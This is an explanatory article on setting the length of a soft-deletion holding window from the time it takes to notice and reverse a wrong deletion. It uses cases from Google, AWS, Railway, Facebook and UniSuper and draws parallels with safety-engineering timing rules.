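# Setting the length of a deletion delay from the time it takes to notice and respond

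## What a deletion delay is and what it protects against

A deletion delay is the time a computer system waits between receiving a request to delete data and destroying it. During the delay, somebody can still cancel the deletion. Email services, cloud providers, social networks and domain-name registries all use such delays, because people and faulty programs delete the wrong things, and intruders delete things on purpose. NetApp, a maker of storage systems, keeps a deleted volume for at least 12 hours by default. Google's file-storage service keeps deleted files for seven days by default, and customers can extend this to as many as 90 days, according to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*. The right length depends mostly on how long people take to notice that a deletion was wrong and then stop it.

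Google Cloud, which rents out computing and storage, delays deletion when a customer shuts down a project, which is a container for a set of machines, databases and files. According to a Google Cloud document last updated in May 2024, the system first sends a suspension signal to the products that hold anything under the project's number. Compute Engine, which runs virtual machines, suspends the project's operations. The project's tables in Bigtable, a database, enter a recovery period of up to 30 days, which leaves time to recover anything someone marked for deletion by accident. When the period ends, Google Cloud sends the same products a second signal and actual deletion begins. It repeats that signal if necessary until the products acknowledge it.

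Deleted data remains on Google Cloud's systems after the recovery period ends. Google Cloud generally takes about two months from the deletion request to clear the data from its active systems, and it commits to removing the data from its backups within about six months of the request. But the process has no step for reversing a deletion after the recovery period, and customers can't count on getting back a remaining copy because nobody has promised to return it.

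The *holding window* is the time between the deletion request and the *purge*, when the data is irreversibly destroyed. During this window, someone can still cancel the deletion. For the Bigtable tables, it lasts up to 30 days. The usual way to create a holding window is *soft deletion*, in which the system marks data as deleted and hides it from normal use but keeps it recoverable for a set time.

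Some commands purge data without any delay. In April 2026, a customer of the hosting company Railway deleted the wrong storage volume, which held production data. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the programming command for deleting volumes acts immediately and permanently, with no grace period. Three weeks later, another customer accidentally deleted a database volume. According to the automated reply in *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), Railway had only queued that volume for destruction, and the customer had 48 hours to restore it through an emailed link.

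*Detection time* runs from the deletion request until someone able to act knows that it was wrong. If a user reports a missing album and the help desk just files the complaint away, detection time is still running. *Response time* runs from that knowledge until somebody has cancelled the deletion or copied the data to safety. This can take one click on a link, or it can take days. Google Cloud estimates that its storage service restores about 10 million files an hour, so restoring a billion files would take about four days.

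*Coverage* is the share of wrong deletions that people notice and cancel before the holding window ends. If an organisation makes 100 wrong deletions in a year and cancels 80 of them in time, its coverage is 80 percent. A 30-day holding window can give very different coverage for a mailbox its owner reads every morning and a folder of receipts its owner opens once a year.

### Whose mistakes a delay catches

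Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large systems, separates three layers of delayed deletion according to who made the mistake. The familiar one is the trash folder, which lets a Gmail user recover a message deleted less than 30 days ago without anyone's help.

Soft deletion, in Google's narrower sense, begins when the user empties the trash. The application can no longer use the data, but support staff can still use administrative tools to undelete it or return it to the owner of a hijacked account. Lazy deletion happens at a lower level, in the storage system itself, and matters for companies that sell storage to other developers. When a customer's application deletes data, it loses access at once, but the provider keeps the data for up to a few weeks.

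| Layer | Who can bring the data back | Main defence against | Second defence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trash folder | The user | User error | – |
| Soft deletion | Authorised administrators | Developer error | User error |
| Lazy deletion | The storage provider | Errors by the provider's own developers | Errors by customers' developers |

Each layer works because the people whose mistakes it protects against cannot reach it. For example, a user who empties the trash does not empty the layer below it. Developers' mistakes are harder to contain, because a new program can bypass a safeguard its author didn't know about. Google found that its worst sudden data losses came from developers who were unfamiliar with existing code and were working on deletion, especially in batch jobs that process large amounts of data. It therefore recommends interfaces that make soft deletion hard to bypass.

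(Usage outside that chapter is looser. Google's own file-storage feature goes by the name "soft delete" even though the storage system runs it, and most vendors use the phrase for any deletion that someone can undo for a while.)

Careful review doesn't remove the need for a deletion delay. Developers at Facebook have to specify what else should be deleted along with an item, such as the photo attached to a comment. In *DELF*, Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues (2020) had an expert check 334 of these rules, which developers had written over four days in June 2019 and which were all subject to review by a colleague. Eight were wrong. Although 97.6 percent were correct, that still meant about two wrong rules a day. Mistakes that deleted too much were roughly twice as common as mistakes that kept too much.

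Soft deletion protects against malicious deletion as well as mistakes, at least in simple cases. Google reports that someone who hijacks an account commonly deletes the owner's data before using the account to send spam, and soft deletion lets the owner recover that data. It helps if the hijacker can't shorten the delay. In Google's file storage, nobody can purge a soft-deleted file early, regardless of who deleted it or why.

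### Whether the item still works during the window

In early 2002, the owner of an internet domain name could lose it almost immediately. Michael Speicher's company lost its name after the registrar, the firm that sold the name, sent renewal notices to an address Speicher no longer used and then deleted the registration. Speicher found out when the company's email and website went down. By then somebody else had registered the name, and it was too late to cancel the deletion.

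ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, proposed in *Redemption Grace Periods for Deleted Names* (2002) that deleted names be held for 30 days and disabled from the start. The owner's website and email would fail on the first day, while the name was still reserved. ICANN wanted the outage because it would alert the owner even if the registrar's contact details were out of date. In a follow-up that March, ICANN (2002) wrote that disabling the name "tends to call attention to the impending deletion".

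In June, ICANN (2002) published a detailed plan that added a command for restoring the domain name to its state before the deletion request. The command would work for 30 days, which was the holding window. The name would then stay reserved for five more days, when nobody could restore it, before going back on sale. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, likewise disables an encryption key as soon as a customer schedules its deletion.

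Other windows leave the item running until the deadline. The best-known case is UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the loss to early 2023, when Google operators set up a private cloud for the fund and left one field blank in an internal tool. The system filled in a fixed term of one year, with automatic deletion at the end. Nobody knew this, and the private cloud ran until the term ended and the system deleted it. UniSuper received no warning because warnings went out only for deletions that customers had requested.

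A window of this type can also be a sensible design. Cloud Custodian, a tool that applies housekeeping rules to cloud accounts, can tag an empty resource group (a folder for cloud resources) for deletion in seven days. If someone adds a resource to the group before then, the tool removes the tag, as Cloud Custodian's *Resource Groups* explains. This cancels the deletion even if nobody knew it was pending.

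Without such a rule, renewed use can wrongly suggest that the deletion has been cancelled. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, a Railway customer, egartei5, had accidentally deleted a database service, recreated it and reattached the old volume. The website was back online, but the volume was still scheduled for deletion on 12 August 2026, and the customer had to ask for a way to stop it. This case may be unusual, since an automated reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* describes Railway's deleted volumes as effectively frozen during their 48-hour deletion delay.

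If an item stops working as soon as someone requests its deletion, whatever depends on it breaks, and the people who rely on it can find out the next time they use it, while the deletion can still be reversed. If the item keeps working until the deadline, they won't notice until it has been purged, unless somebody reads a notice or checks a list of pending deletions.

### Backups and confirmation prompts

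A holding window starts when someone requests a deletion, and it preserves the item as it stood at that moment. This differs from a backup, which a system makes on a schedule before anyone has asked for a deletion, and which can therefore be hours or days older than the deleted item.

The difference is clearest in recovery. In July 2018, Facebook's developers discovered that a bug had deleted hundreds of millions of videos. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues report that each video consisted of several files in one data store and tens of records in another. The two stores had separate backups, and nothing in either showed which pieces belonged together. Recovery took 70 days and more than ten engineering teams.

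Facebook's newer deletion system logs everything each deletion removes, in order, and keeps the entries for 90 days. In October 2019, a different bug let Instagram users delete about 17,000 photos that belonged to other people. One product engineer and one on-call engineer handled the recovery, which took about ten days.

Netflix's deletion service similarly copies every deleted row in full to a journal in cheap storage. Arvind and Liu explain in *Architecting a Centralized Platform for Data Deletion at Netflix* that engineers restore a row by reinserting it with its original timestamp plus one millisecond. The database keeps the latest write, so anything written after the deletion stays in place. Both logs are copies, but they serve as holding windows because they exist to undo particular deletions within a fixed time.

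Backups are useful when a deletion bypasses the holding window or destroys it. UniSuper's backups were in a separate storage service in the same region, and the deletion did not affect them. Together with third-party backup software, they were instrumental in the recovery, which still took several days of round-the-clock work. Google Cloud advises customers either to lock a project against deletion or to keep copies of critical data in a different project. Backups can also be deleted by mistake, and they can have their own holding window. AWS's *Recycle Bin API Reference* (2026) covers deleted snapshots as well as deleted volumes, which snapshots back up.

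Replication, which keeps several live copies in sync, is no substitute for either. Google points out that replication will spread a mistaken deletion to every copy, probably before anyone can isolate the problem.

A confirmation prompt is a different safeguard from a deletion delay, and AWS uses both for encryption keys. AWS's *Schedule key deletion* describes a procedure in which the customer enters a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, ticks a box to confirm, and then schedules the deletion. The box helps with a slip of the hand, but the person ticking it may be the one making the mistake. It does little for someone who is sure and wrong, as people who pick the wrong volume usually are, and nothing against an intruder, who can tick it too. The waiting period gives the customer time to reconsider and other people a chance to object.

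### A window that nobody notices in time

A deletion delay protects nothing if it ends before anyone notices the deletion. UniSuper had a year between the mistake and the destruction, longer than any delay mentioned so far, but it did not help because nobody knew there was anything to cancel.

The same is true of backups, as Facebook's lost videos show. Engineers traced the bug from user reports 100 days after it had entered the code, which was longer than the company kept its backups, so some videos were permanently lost. With the 90-day retention that Cohn-Gordon and colleagues give, videos deleted in roughly the first ten days would already have been unrecoverable when the bug was found.

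Netflix based its delay on how long it takes to notice problems. Arvind says they usually show up within a week, and the journal keeps rows for 30 days to leave a buffer. Google sees most of its cases within 60 days. A three-week buffer may well be enough for Netflix, but in the Facebook case a 30-day journal would have held only the last month of deletions, and the 70 days of deletions before that would already have been purged.

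## The rule: the window must outlast noticing plus responding

People can undo a wrong deletion only if they notice it and act before the purge. Let W be the length of the holding window, D the detection time and R the response time. They can save the data only if

W ≥ D + R

Suppose someone deletes a shared folder on 1 March. On 20 March a colleague notices it is missing, and needs two more days to reach an administrator and get it back. The time to notice, D, is 19 days and the time to respond, R, is two, so a 21-day window is just long enough. A 20-day window is too short, even though the colleague noticed with a day to spare. It's easy to make this mistake, because people naturally ask how long they would take to notice a deletion and forget to add R.

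An organisation has to choose W in advance, though, and D and R differ from one deletion to the next. So the usable form of the rule is about probability:

P(D + R ≤ W) ≥ c

Here c is the coverage the organisation wants. The shortest window that reaches 95 percent coverage is the 95th percentile of D + R, the time within which people notice and reverse 95 out of 100 wrong deletions. How high to set c depends on the harm of losing the data and the burden of keeping it. Wrong deletions that nobody ever notices limit coverage. If there are 8 of these in every 100, D is infinite for those 8, and coverage can't exceed 92 percent however long the window is.

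### Why the average misleads

Detection times vary widely. Staff may notice a missing production database within minutes, while someone whose song was deleted from Google Music may not notice until they next try to play it. If most wrong deletions are noticed within days and a few only after months, the distribution of detection times has a long tail.

The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a convenient model for such times. In an invented example, D + R has a median of 1 day and a 95th percentile of 30 days. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is ln(30)/1.645, or about 2.07. A window of W days then has coverage Φ(ln(W)/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

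| Holding window | Coverage (illustrative) | Losses per 1,000 wrong deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 500 |
| 2 days | 63% | 370 |
| 7 days | 83% | 170 |
| 14 days | 90% | 100 |
| 30 days | 95% | 50 |
| 90 days | 98.5% | 15 |

The mean of this distribution is e^(σ²/2), about 8.5 days. An organisation that sets its window to the mean gets 85 percent coverage and loses three times as many items as it would with a 30-day window. If it uses the median instead, it loses half the items by definition.

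The mean is also hard to estimate. In this example, the slowest 5 percent of cases take 113 days on average and account for two-thirds of the mean. More than a third of samples of 20 past incidents would contain none of these cases, and an organisation with such a sample would badly underestimate its mean. It would also underestimate its 95th percentile, because with 20 incidents that estimate depends on the slowest one or two.

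The median is easier to estimate, but it contains no information about the tail. If people at a different organisation catch half of the outstanding wrong deletions every day, its median is also one day, but its 95th percentile is only 4.3 days. Two organisations with the same median detection time can therefore need windows that differ by a factor of seven.

Each extra day of delay saves fewer items than the one before. Going from two days to seven saves nearly 200 more items per 1,000, while going from 30 days to 90 saves about 35. To save 99 percent of items, this organisation would need a window of about 123 days.

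### Combining separate estimates

The time to notice (D) and the time to respond (R) often come from different records. Support tickets may show how long people took to notice a problem, and the on-call log may show how long engineers took to fix it. If the records can be matched, it's best to add D and R for each incident and take the percentile of the sums.

If they can't, adding the two 95th percentiles guarantees only 90 percent coverage, because 5 percent of deletions may exceed the detection figure and a different 5 percent the response figure. Adding the two 97.5th percentiles guarantees 95 percent. At most 2.5 percent of deletions exceed the first figure and at most 2.5 percent the second, so at most 5 percent exceed either, and the rest fit within the sum. This is the union bound, and it holds whether slow detection and slow response tend to occur together, tend to occur separately,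 or are independent.

If the curve above describes detection time alone, and response time is lognormal with a median of four hours and a 95th percentile of two days, then the 97.5th percentiles are about 57.6 days for detection and 3.2 days for response. Adding them gives a window of about 61 days.

The 5 percent doesn't have to be split evenly. Detection has the longer tail, so each extra percentile adds more days to detection than to response. If the organisation allows 4.5 percent of deletions to exceed the detection figure and 0.5 percent to exceed the response figure, it needs 33.3 days for detection and 8.2 days for response. The total is about 41.5 days instead of 61, with the same guarantee.

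Even 41 days is conservative. If D and R were independent, about 31 days would be enough. If the slowest detections always came with the slowest responses, as might happen with deletions just before a holiday, the 95th percentiles would add up to 32 days. The bound is higher because it also covers the unusual case where slow detections and slow responses fall on different deletions, so that each causes its own losses. The guarantee also depends on accurate percentiles, and a 99.5th percentile taken from 50 incidents is an extrapolation.

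### What Google's 60 days can support

Google lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common lengths for soft deletion. It attributes the choice to company policy, law, storage costs, pricing and market positioning, especially where much of the data is short-lived. It mentions detection time only as a reason not to go beyond 60 days. In Google's experience, people report or detect most account hijackings and data problems within that time, so the case for a longer delay "may not be strong".

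But "the majority" could mean 52 percent or 97 percent. On the illustrative curve above, 60 days gives nearly 98 percent coverage and extending the window to 90 days adds less than one percentage point, so Google's conclusion is right. If the median were 55 days with the same spread, a majority of cases, 52 percent, would still come to light within 60 days. But a 60-day window would lose almost half of the data, extending it to 90 days would add seven or eight points, and 95 percent coverage would take about four and a half years. Google's real figure may well be close to the first case, but Google hasn't published the distribution.

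The figure has other problems as evidence for a 60-day limit. It combines hijackings with data problems, which may take very different amounts of time to detect. If 90 of 100 cases were hijackings that the owners noticed within a month, and the other ten were software bugs that nobody noticed for half a year, 90 percent of cases would be noticed within 60 days, but a 60-day window would still miss the start of every bug. Google also can't count cases that nobody reported or detected. And the figure covers only the time to notice, so a 60-day window leaves no time to respond to a case noticed on day 60.

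The same chapter offers some evidence of a tail. Google studied 19 of its data recoveries and found that the most challenging ones involved low-grade corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks to months after the bug went live. Nineteen cases are too few to estimate a percentile, and companies don't attempt a recovery after every small mistake. Still, the study suggests that the slow cases are among the ones that matter most.

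Google also contrasts sudden losses with gradual ones. If a million rows shrink to ten within a minute, somebody will probably notice quickly. If a bug deletes ten rows a minute for weeks, it may take days for the right person to notice. After three weeks, the loss reaches about 300,000 rows.

For a creeping loss, a window can save part of the data. Suppose a bug deletes items at a steady rate for L days before anyone notices and stops it, and rescuing the items takes another R days. A window of W days saves a share of

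(W − R) / L

as long as that is between 0 and 1. With a bug that ran for 60 days, a 30-day window and a five-day response, the share is 25/60, or 42 percent. If the responders can pause all purges as soon as they learn of the bug, R hardly matters and the share rises to 50 percent. That makes a pause switch a cheap alternative to a longer window, at least for this kind of loss.

### The same rule in safety engineering

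Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for chemical plants have long used this inequality. They call the limit the process safety time, which EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines as the period between a failure in the plant or its controls and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does nothing. The failure corresponds to the wrong deletion, and the hazardous event to the purge. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems, requires the safety function to bring the plant to a safe state within the process safety time.

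In a plant, the chemistry fixes the time limit, so engineers look for equipment that is fast enough. The designer of a deletion delay can choose the time limit, but it is hard to change how quickly people notice and respond.

**When the clock starts.** Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and sits on the IEC 61511 committee, argued in a January 2025 podcast that the standard's clock starts too early. In his example, a pump that cools a reactor fails. The coolant keeps moving for a while, the reactor warms slowly, and the sensor itself takes time to heat up. Minutes may pass before the temperature reaches the level that triggers the shutdown. Those minutes belong to the process safety time, but the equipment can't use them. The committee therefore planned to base the requirement on a "maximum equipment response time", which starts at the trigger. (In February 2026, IEC (2026), the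 standard's publisher, was still selling the 2016 edition.)

A holding window can have the same kind of dead time. If a deleted item keeps working for the first 20 days of a 30-day window, and nobody reads the notices, people have only 10 days to notice and respond. The inequality still applies if D is counted from the deletion request, so that it includes the 20 silent days. The error is to compare the whole window with only the time people take to react to a visible failure.

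Carmakers call their version of this window the fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) explains that the car-safety standard ISO 26262 defines it as the *minimum* time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. Likewise, W should be the shortest deletion window a provider promises. NetApp's "at least 12 hours" can serve as W, but Google Cloud's "up to 30 days" for Bigtable tables can't, because it sets no minimum.

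Carmakers must also divide the interval between detection and reaction, but *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) says the standard offers very little guidance on how to do so. The end of the interval is also harder for carmakers to determine, because current practice relies on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins, while a deletion system can record the purge date.

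Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* states that when a safety system tests itself at intervals, the test interval plus the reaction time must be less than the process safety time. The full interval counts because, in the worst case, a fault appears just after a test and isn't detected until the next one. For safety networks, engineers add the maximum guaranteed time of each part rather than use a root-mean-square sum, which would give a smaller total by assuming that the parts are rarely all slow at once. The union bound is similarly cautious, but it uses percentiles because nobody can guarantee a maximum time for a person to notice a missing file.

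Marszal wants a separate limit for each component, because a valve supplier can't use a limit for the whole system. His standard allocation of ten seconds gives one second to the sensor, one to the controller and eight to the valve, since valves move slowly. A 30-inch valve may need 30 seconds, and the engineers then have to check that the plant can wait that long. The corresponding slow step in a deletion system is restoring a large number of files. Restoring a billion takes about four days at Google Cloud's estimated rate, so a team that plans for a one-click undo will underestimate R.

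A common rule of thumb is that the safety function should need less than half of the available time. According to Marszal, nothing requires this, provided the function is faster than the limit. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls the rule somewhat arbitrary. The margin allows for equipment slowing down with age, as valves stick and sensors foul. Over ten years, the 50 percent rule allows response times to grow by about 7 percent a year, compounded. Dearden finds that disconcertingly high for most equipment and suggests 0.5 percent a year where engineers expect no significant slowing and 2 percent for clean sensors and valves.

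Noticing and responding also slow down as data grows, alert addresses go out of date, and the person who knew the restore procedure leaves. If the billion files grow by 20 percent a year and the restore rate stays the same, a restore that takes four days now will take ten in five years. An organisation can estimate its own growth rate from recovery drills. Dearden recommends testing often at first and then stretching the interval, for example to 3, 6 and 12 months, if the results hold up. Drills also let the organisation measure R instead of guessing it. When Gmail lost user data in February 2011, Google had already simulated such restores many times, and it finished restoring all the accounts within several hours of its initial estimate.

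The UK's safety regulator, HSE, allows a plant's safety function to include an operator who responds to an alarm, but with conditions (*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*). In its guidance to an earlier edition of the standard, IEC (2003) asked for operator training, a written description of the response, and evidence that the operator has enough time to respond. A plant could claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk unless it designed the alarm, the operator's role and the shutdown switch as a full safety system.

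A tenfold reduction means stopping nine events in ten, or 90 percent coverage. The comparison is loose, because plant operators may have minutes to respond, while the owner of a deleted file has weeks. But an organisation that expects 95 percent coverage from an email notice and a busy administrator expects more than a chemical plant could claim for an ordinary alarm.

In maintenance, the equivalent of the holding window is the P-F interval. It runs from P, when an inspector could first detect a developing fault, to F, when the part fails. According to Reliabilityweb, the interval has to be long enough to detect the fault, plan the work and finish the repair. These steps correspond to the time to notice plus the time to respond (D + R).

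The convention is to inspect at half the P-F interval. Gary West, in another article for Reliabilityweb, argues that this is too rarely for dangerous faults, because an inspector can look at a fault and miss it. West uses two formulas from the US Naval Air Systems Command:

I = PF / n

n = ln(P_acc) / ln(1 − θ)

I is the time between inspections, PF is the P-F interval, and n is the number of inspections that fit into that interval. θ is the probability that one inspection finds the fault, and P_acc is the acceptable probability that every inspection misses it. If each inspection misses with probability 1 − θ, n inspections all miss with probability (1 − θ)^n, and the second formula sets that equal to P_acc.

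West's example is a structure held together by 12 hidden bolts, with a P-F interval of two years. An inspector finds a loosening bolt 90 percent of the time, and the owner accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapse. This gives five inspections in the two years, one every 0.4 years, where the convention would give one a year.

For deletions, the interval between reviews is (W − R)/n, where W is the window, R is the response time and n is the number of reviews. With a 30-day window and a three-day response, suppose each review of deleted items catches 80 percent of the mistaken deletions. To miss no more than 1 percent, the organisation needs n = 2.9, rounded up to three reviews, or one every nine days.

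This calculation assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching the mistake, which is doubtful for deletions. A reviewer who doesn't recognise a file name the first time probably won't recognise it the third time, and a script that never checks a certain folder will miss a mistaken deletion there every time. Reviews by three different people, or three different checks, come closer to meeting this assumption.

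Some metal parts fail by brittle fracture, where a crack becomes detectable at almost the same moment as the part breaks. The Ministry of Defence's *Guide to Developing and Sustaining Preventive Maintenance Programmes* (2009), written for UK military aircraft, warns that this may leave too little time for any inspection to work. If the safety risk is intolerable and no maintenance task is effective, the guide requires a redesign or another change, such as a new operating procedure.

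UniSuper's private cloud failed in this way, since it kept running until it was deleted. Doubling the one-year term would only have postponed the loss, because D would have grown along with W. Such a system needs to be redesigned so that it disables the item at the start of the window, as ICANN's does for domain names.

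## Deletions noticed only when something is next used

Disabling an item at the start of the window makes its loss noticeable, but only when someone tries to use it. Visitors to a busy website run into the failure within minutes. A spreadsheet that an accountant opens once a quarter can be missing for about three months before anyone finds out. Most discoveries of wrong deletions probably happen this way, when a person or program needs something and can't get it. Google makes a similar point about broken backups by comparing them to a light bulb, which has often failed some time before people flick the switch and find out.

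### The gap between uses

Suppose people use an item every G days, and someone wrongly deletes it at a random moment between two uses. The wait until the next use can be anything from zero to G days, all equally likely, so the average wait is G/2. For the quarterly spreadsheet that is about 45 days. If the response takes R days, a holding window of W days catches a share of

(W − R) / G

of such deletions, as long as that is between 0 and 1.

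If uses come at random, averaging one every G days, the average wait is G days, compared with G/2 for regular use, and the 95th percentile is about 3G. Coverage is then 1 − e^(−(W − R)/G). The table shows regular and random use for a 30-day window and a two-day response.

| Average gap between uses | 95th percentile of the wait (regular use) | 95th percentile of the wait (random use) | Coverage (regular use) | Coverage (random use) |
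|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 6.7 days | 21 days | 100% | 98% |
| 30 days | 28.5 days | 90 days | 93% | 61% |
| 91 days | 86 days | 273 days | 31% | 26% |
| 365 days | 347 days | 1,093 days | 8% | 7% |

A 30-day deletion delay works well for things people use every week but hardly at all for things they use once a year. For things they use monthly, how well it works depends heavily on how evenly spaced the uses are.

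Use in bursts is worse still. Suppose someone opens a folder of tax papers on ten consecutive days each spring and not at all on the other 355. The average gap between uses is 36.5 days, but a random deletion will almost always fall in the long gap, so the average wait until the next use is 174 days. A 30-day window with a two-day response would catch only 10 percent of such deletions.

An organisation that logs access to its files can calculate this for its own data. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the gaps between uses in the log, coverage is

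Σ min(gᵢ, W − R) / Σ gᵢ

because a deletion can be caught in time only if it falls within the last W − R days of a gap. The log has to go back far enough to include the annual uses. It also helps to remove automated reads first. A nightly indexing job may open every file, which makes all the gaps look like one day, but it may not complain when a file disappears.

These formulas assume that deletions happen at random moments, but people often delete files just after finishing a task. If a colleague clears out the accountant's folder the day after the quarterly report, nearly a full quarter passes before the accountant notices. For periodic work, planning for the whole gap between uses is therefore safer than planning for half of it.

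### Google Music, February and March 2012

The next use also has to lead to a report, and the report has to reach someone who understands it. In 2012, Google redesigned the pipeline that removed deleted songs from Google Music because the old one could no longer keep up with the amount of data. The new pipeline first ran on 6 February and removed metadata, the records that describe each song and point to its audio file. Nothing seemed wrong, so Google let a second stage remove the audio as well.

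On the afternoon of 6 March, a user reported that the service was skipping tracks that had played without trouble before. Engineers investigated a possible streaming problem. On 7 March, one of them found that a track's metadata no longer pointed to any audio, and then that the deletion pipeline had removed the reference. The team switched the pipeline off and wrote a batch job to measure the damage. On 8 March, the results showed that the pipeline had wrongly removed about 600,000 audio references, affecting 21,000 users.

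A 30-day window that started with the first run would have ended on 7 March, since 2012 was a leap year, one day after the complaint and one day before the team knew which songs to rescue. Detection continued after the complaint because nobody yet knew that a deletion was to blame. It took 30 days, so a 30-day window would have left no time to respond. The engineers could have saved the first day's songs only by finding the cause and stopping all purges within hours.

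Of the common lengths that Google lists for soft deletion, 15 days would have lost everything from the first run, which alone removed hundreds of thousands of tracks. A 45-day window would have left two weeks after the measurement. (These comparisons count from the first run. The audio went in a later stage, so a window for the audio files alone would have started and ended later.)

Google had to rely on tape backups instead. It found 436,223 of the tracks on more than 5,000 tapes, and users got those songs back on 13 March. The pipeline had deleted the other 161,000 before Google could back them up. Most were store-bought or promotional tracks, which the store still had. The rest were users' own uploads, and Google had to prompt the users' apps to upload them again, which took more than a week. A long enough holding window would have kept those uploads too.

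It took a month for a complaint from any of the 21,000 affected users to lead to the cause. If they had all lost songs on the first day, that would be 609,000 days of individual use, but the true figure is lower because later runs also deleted songs. The delay seems less surprising given that the loss averaged only about 29 tracks per user and a skipped track looks like a glitch. People would probably have complained sooner if the player had stopped and displayed a message that the song had been deleted.

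In Google's study of 19 recoveries, the most common losses that users could see came from software bugs that deleted data or broke the references between records, and Google Music's bug did both. The hardest cases took weeks to months to surface, so Google Music's, at 30 days, may have been one of the quicker ones.

### Disabling a key before destroying it

With *disable first*, a system makes a resource unusable but recoverable before destroying it, as AWS does with encryption keys. A customer can encrypt any amount of data with one key, and destroying the key makes nearly all of that data permanently unreadable. AWS keeps no count of the data, so it can't tell the customer how much there is. The waiting period before the key is destroyed can be 7 to 30 days, with a default of 30, and any request to AWS to use the key during that time returns an error.

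But an error message that nobody reads doesn't end the detection time. AWS's *Creating an Amazon CloudWatch alarm to detect usage* describes how to send an email when a person or program tries to use a key that is pending deletion. The customer has to set this up, using a log of account activity, a filter that looks for the relevant error message, an alarm that goes off at the first match, and a confirmed email address.

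The email shows only that the alarm has changed from "OK" to "Alarm", so the recipient has to find the key and the attempted operation in the log. Someone who took over the mailbox after the alarm was set up may not know to do this. If the alarm works and the recipient knows what to do, detection time is roughly the gap between uses plus the time it takes to read the email and check the log.

### When things keep working without the key

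The disable-first approach assumes that everything that depends on an item will fail when the item is disabled, but an encrypted disk on AWS can keep working after the customer disables its main key. According to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*, each encrypted disk has its own data key, which AWS stores in encrypted form alongside the disk. When someone attaches the disk to a virtual machine, AWS uses the customer's main key to decrypt the data key, then keeps the data key in the machine's hardware. From then on, reading from and writing to the disk requires only the data key.

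If someone now schedules the main key for deletion, the disk keeps working. No program uses the main key, so there is no error and the alarm doesn't go off. AWS notes in a post on its security blog that a disk in production can run like this for months or years. When someone detaches the disk, AWS removes the data key from the hardware, and the next attempt to attach the disk fails. During the waiting period, the customer can fix this by cancelling the deletion and enabling the key again. Once the period ends, nobody can decrypt the disk's data key, and the data is lost.

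For such a disk, the relevant gap is the time between attachments, however often the machine reads it. If the owner detaches and reattaches the disk every 90 days, a 30-day waiting period has a one-in-three chance of including the failed attachment, and a seven-day period has about an 8 percent chance.

The failure can also be hard to interpret. AWS's *How do I resolve launch or start failures* describes machines that begin to start and then shut down, or that produce a generic "Client error on launch". The person on duty has to work out that a key is the cause, which adds to the detection time.

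After the purge, the machine can still read the disk for as long as it stays attached, so somebody who learns about the deleted key in time can still save the files by copying them to a disk protected by a different key. But they have to know not to restart the machine or detach the disk first, and many people would try restarting a server that seemed to be in trouble.

The problem is worse for AWS keys that come in pairs, where anyone with the public key can encrypt a message but only the private key, which AWS holds, can decrypt it. Customers can download the public key and share it, and AWS warns that scheduling the deletion has no effect on these copies. People who hold a copy get no notice or error, and the alarm can't detect when they use it outside AWS.

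Suppose a company's partners send it encrypted reports throughout a quarter, and an analyst decrypts them all at the end. If someone schedules the key for deletion at the start of the quarter, AWS will destroy it within about a month. The analyst then can't read any of the reports, including those that partners encrypted after the key was gone. The loss keeps growing until somebody tells the partners to stop, whereas an ordinary mistaken deletion destroys only what existed at the time.

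Before customers delete a key pair, AWS recommends that they check the logs for downloads of the public key and make sure nobody outside AWS still uses it. It also tells them to verify that no disk or disk snapshot still depends on a key, however long ago the last call was. Both checks look for dependencies directly, so they can find a problem on the first day, whereas a failure might take a year to appear.

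### Why past use doesn't settle future need

On 27 April 2026, AWS (2026) announced that it was recording the last use of every key, so customers can see whether anything has used a key recently. Tracking had begun on 23 April in most regions. Each record includes the time and type of the last successful operation and a reference to the full log entry. Customers also see the last-use date when they schedule a deletion, so they can still change their minds. Before this, they had to search their activity logs, and anything older than 90 days was available only if they had arranged to keep it.

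A key with an empty usage record may still have been used. AWS's *Determine past usage of a KMS key* tells customers to compare the key's creation date with the date tracking started. If the key was created after tracking started, an empty record means it has never been used. If the key is older, the record covers only the time since tracking started. In December 2026 that is little more than seven months, so a key used only by a job that runs every February would appear never to have been used.

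The same release added a condition that customers can put in a key's policy, which sets who may do what with the key. AWS gives an example that blocks anyone from disabling a key or scheduling its deletion if it was used in the past 365 days. This prevents some mistaken deletions, as well as the outage that disabling a key that is still in use would cause.

But the condition mostly protects keys whose deletion people would have noticed quickly. If a program calls a key every hour, the first error comes within an hour. The condition doesn't protect a key that people use every 18 months, or the key to a disk that someone attached 13 months ago and has never detached. Those are also the keys whose deletion is most likely to go unnoticed during a 30-day waiting period.

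A long idle time makes it more likely that nobody needs the key, which is why people check last use before deleting things. But if somebody does need the key, its uses are far apart, and the next failure may be a long way off. Suppose a yearly job last used a key 200 days ago. It will next need the key in 165 days, so a 30-day waiting period that starts today will end 135 days before the job runs. A key that has been idle for longer should therefore, if anything, get a longer waiting period.

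Some uses follow no schedule. AWS's post mentions keys that go unused for months but are still needed to decrypt files in a compliance case or to recover from a disaster. A company might go ten years without needing its disaster-recovery key. Nobody could tell that key from an abandoned one by looking at past use, so somebody has to know what the key is for.

AWS therefore advises customers to disable an apparently unused key first and watch the log for failed attempts to use it. A customer can enable a disabled key again at any time, because disabling doesn't start a countdown. This allows a much longer test than the 30-day maximum. A customer can leave the key disabled for a year, so that every annual job has had a chance to fail, and only then schedule the deletion with a further 30 days to cancel. (AWS's example policy makes this slower, since it blocks disabling too. The customer would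 have to wait for a year without any use before starting the year-long test.)

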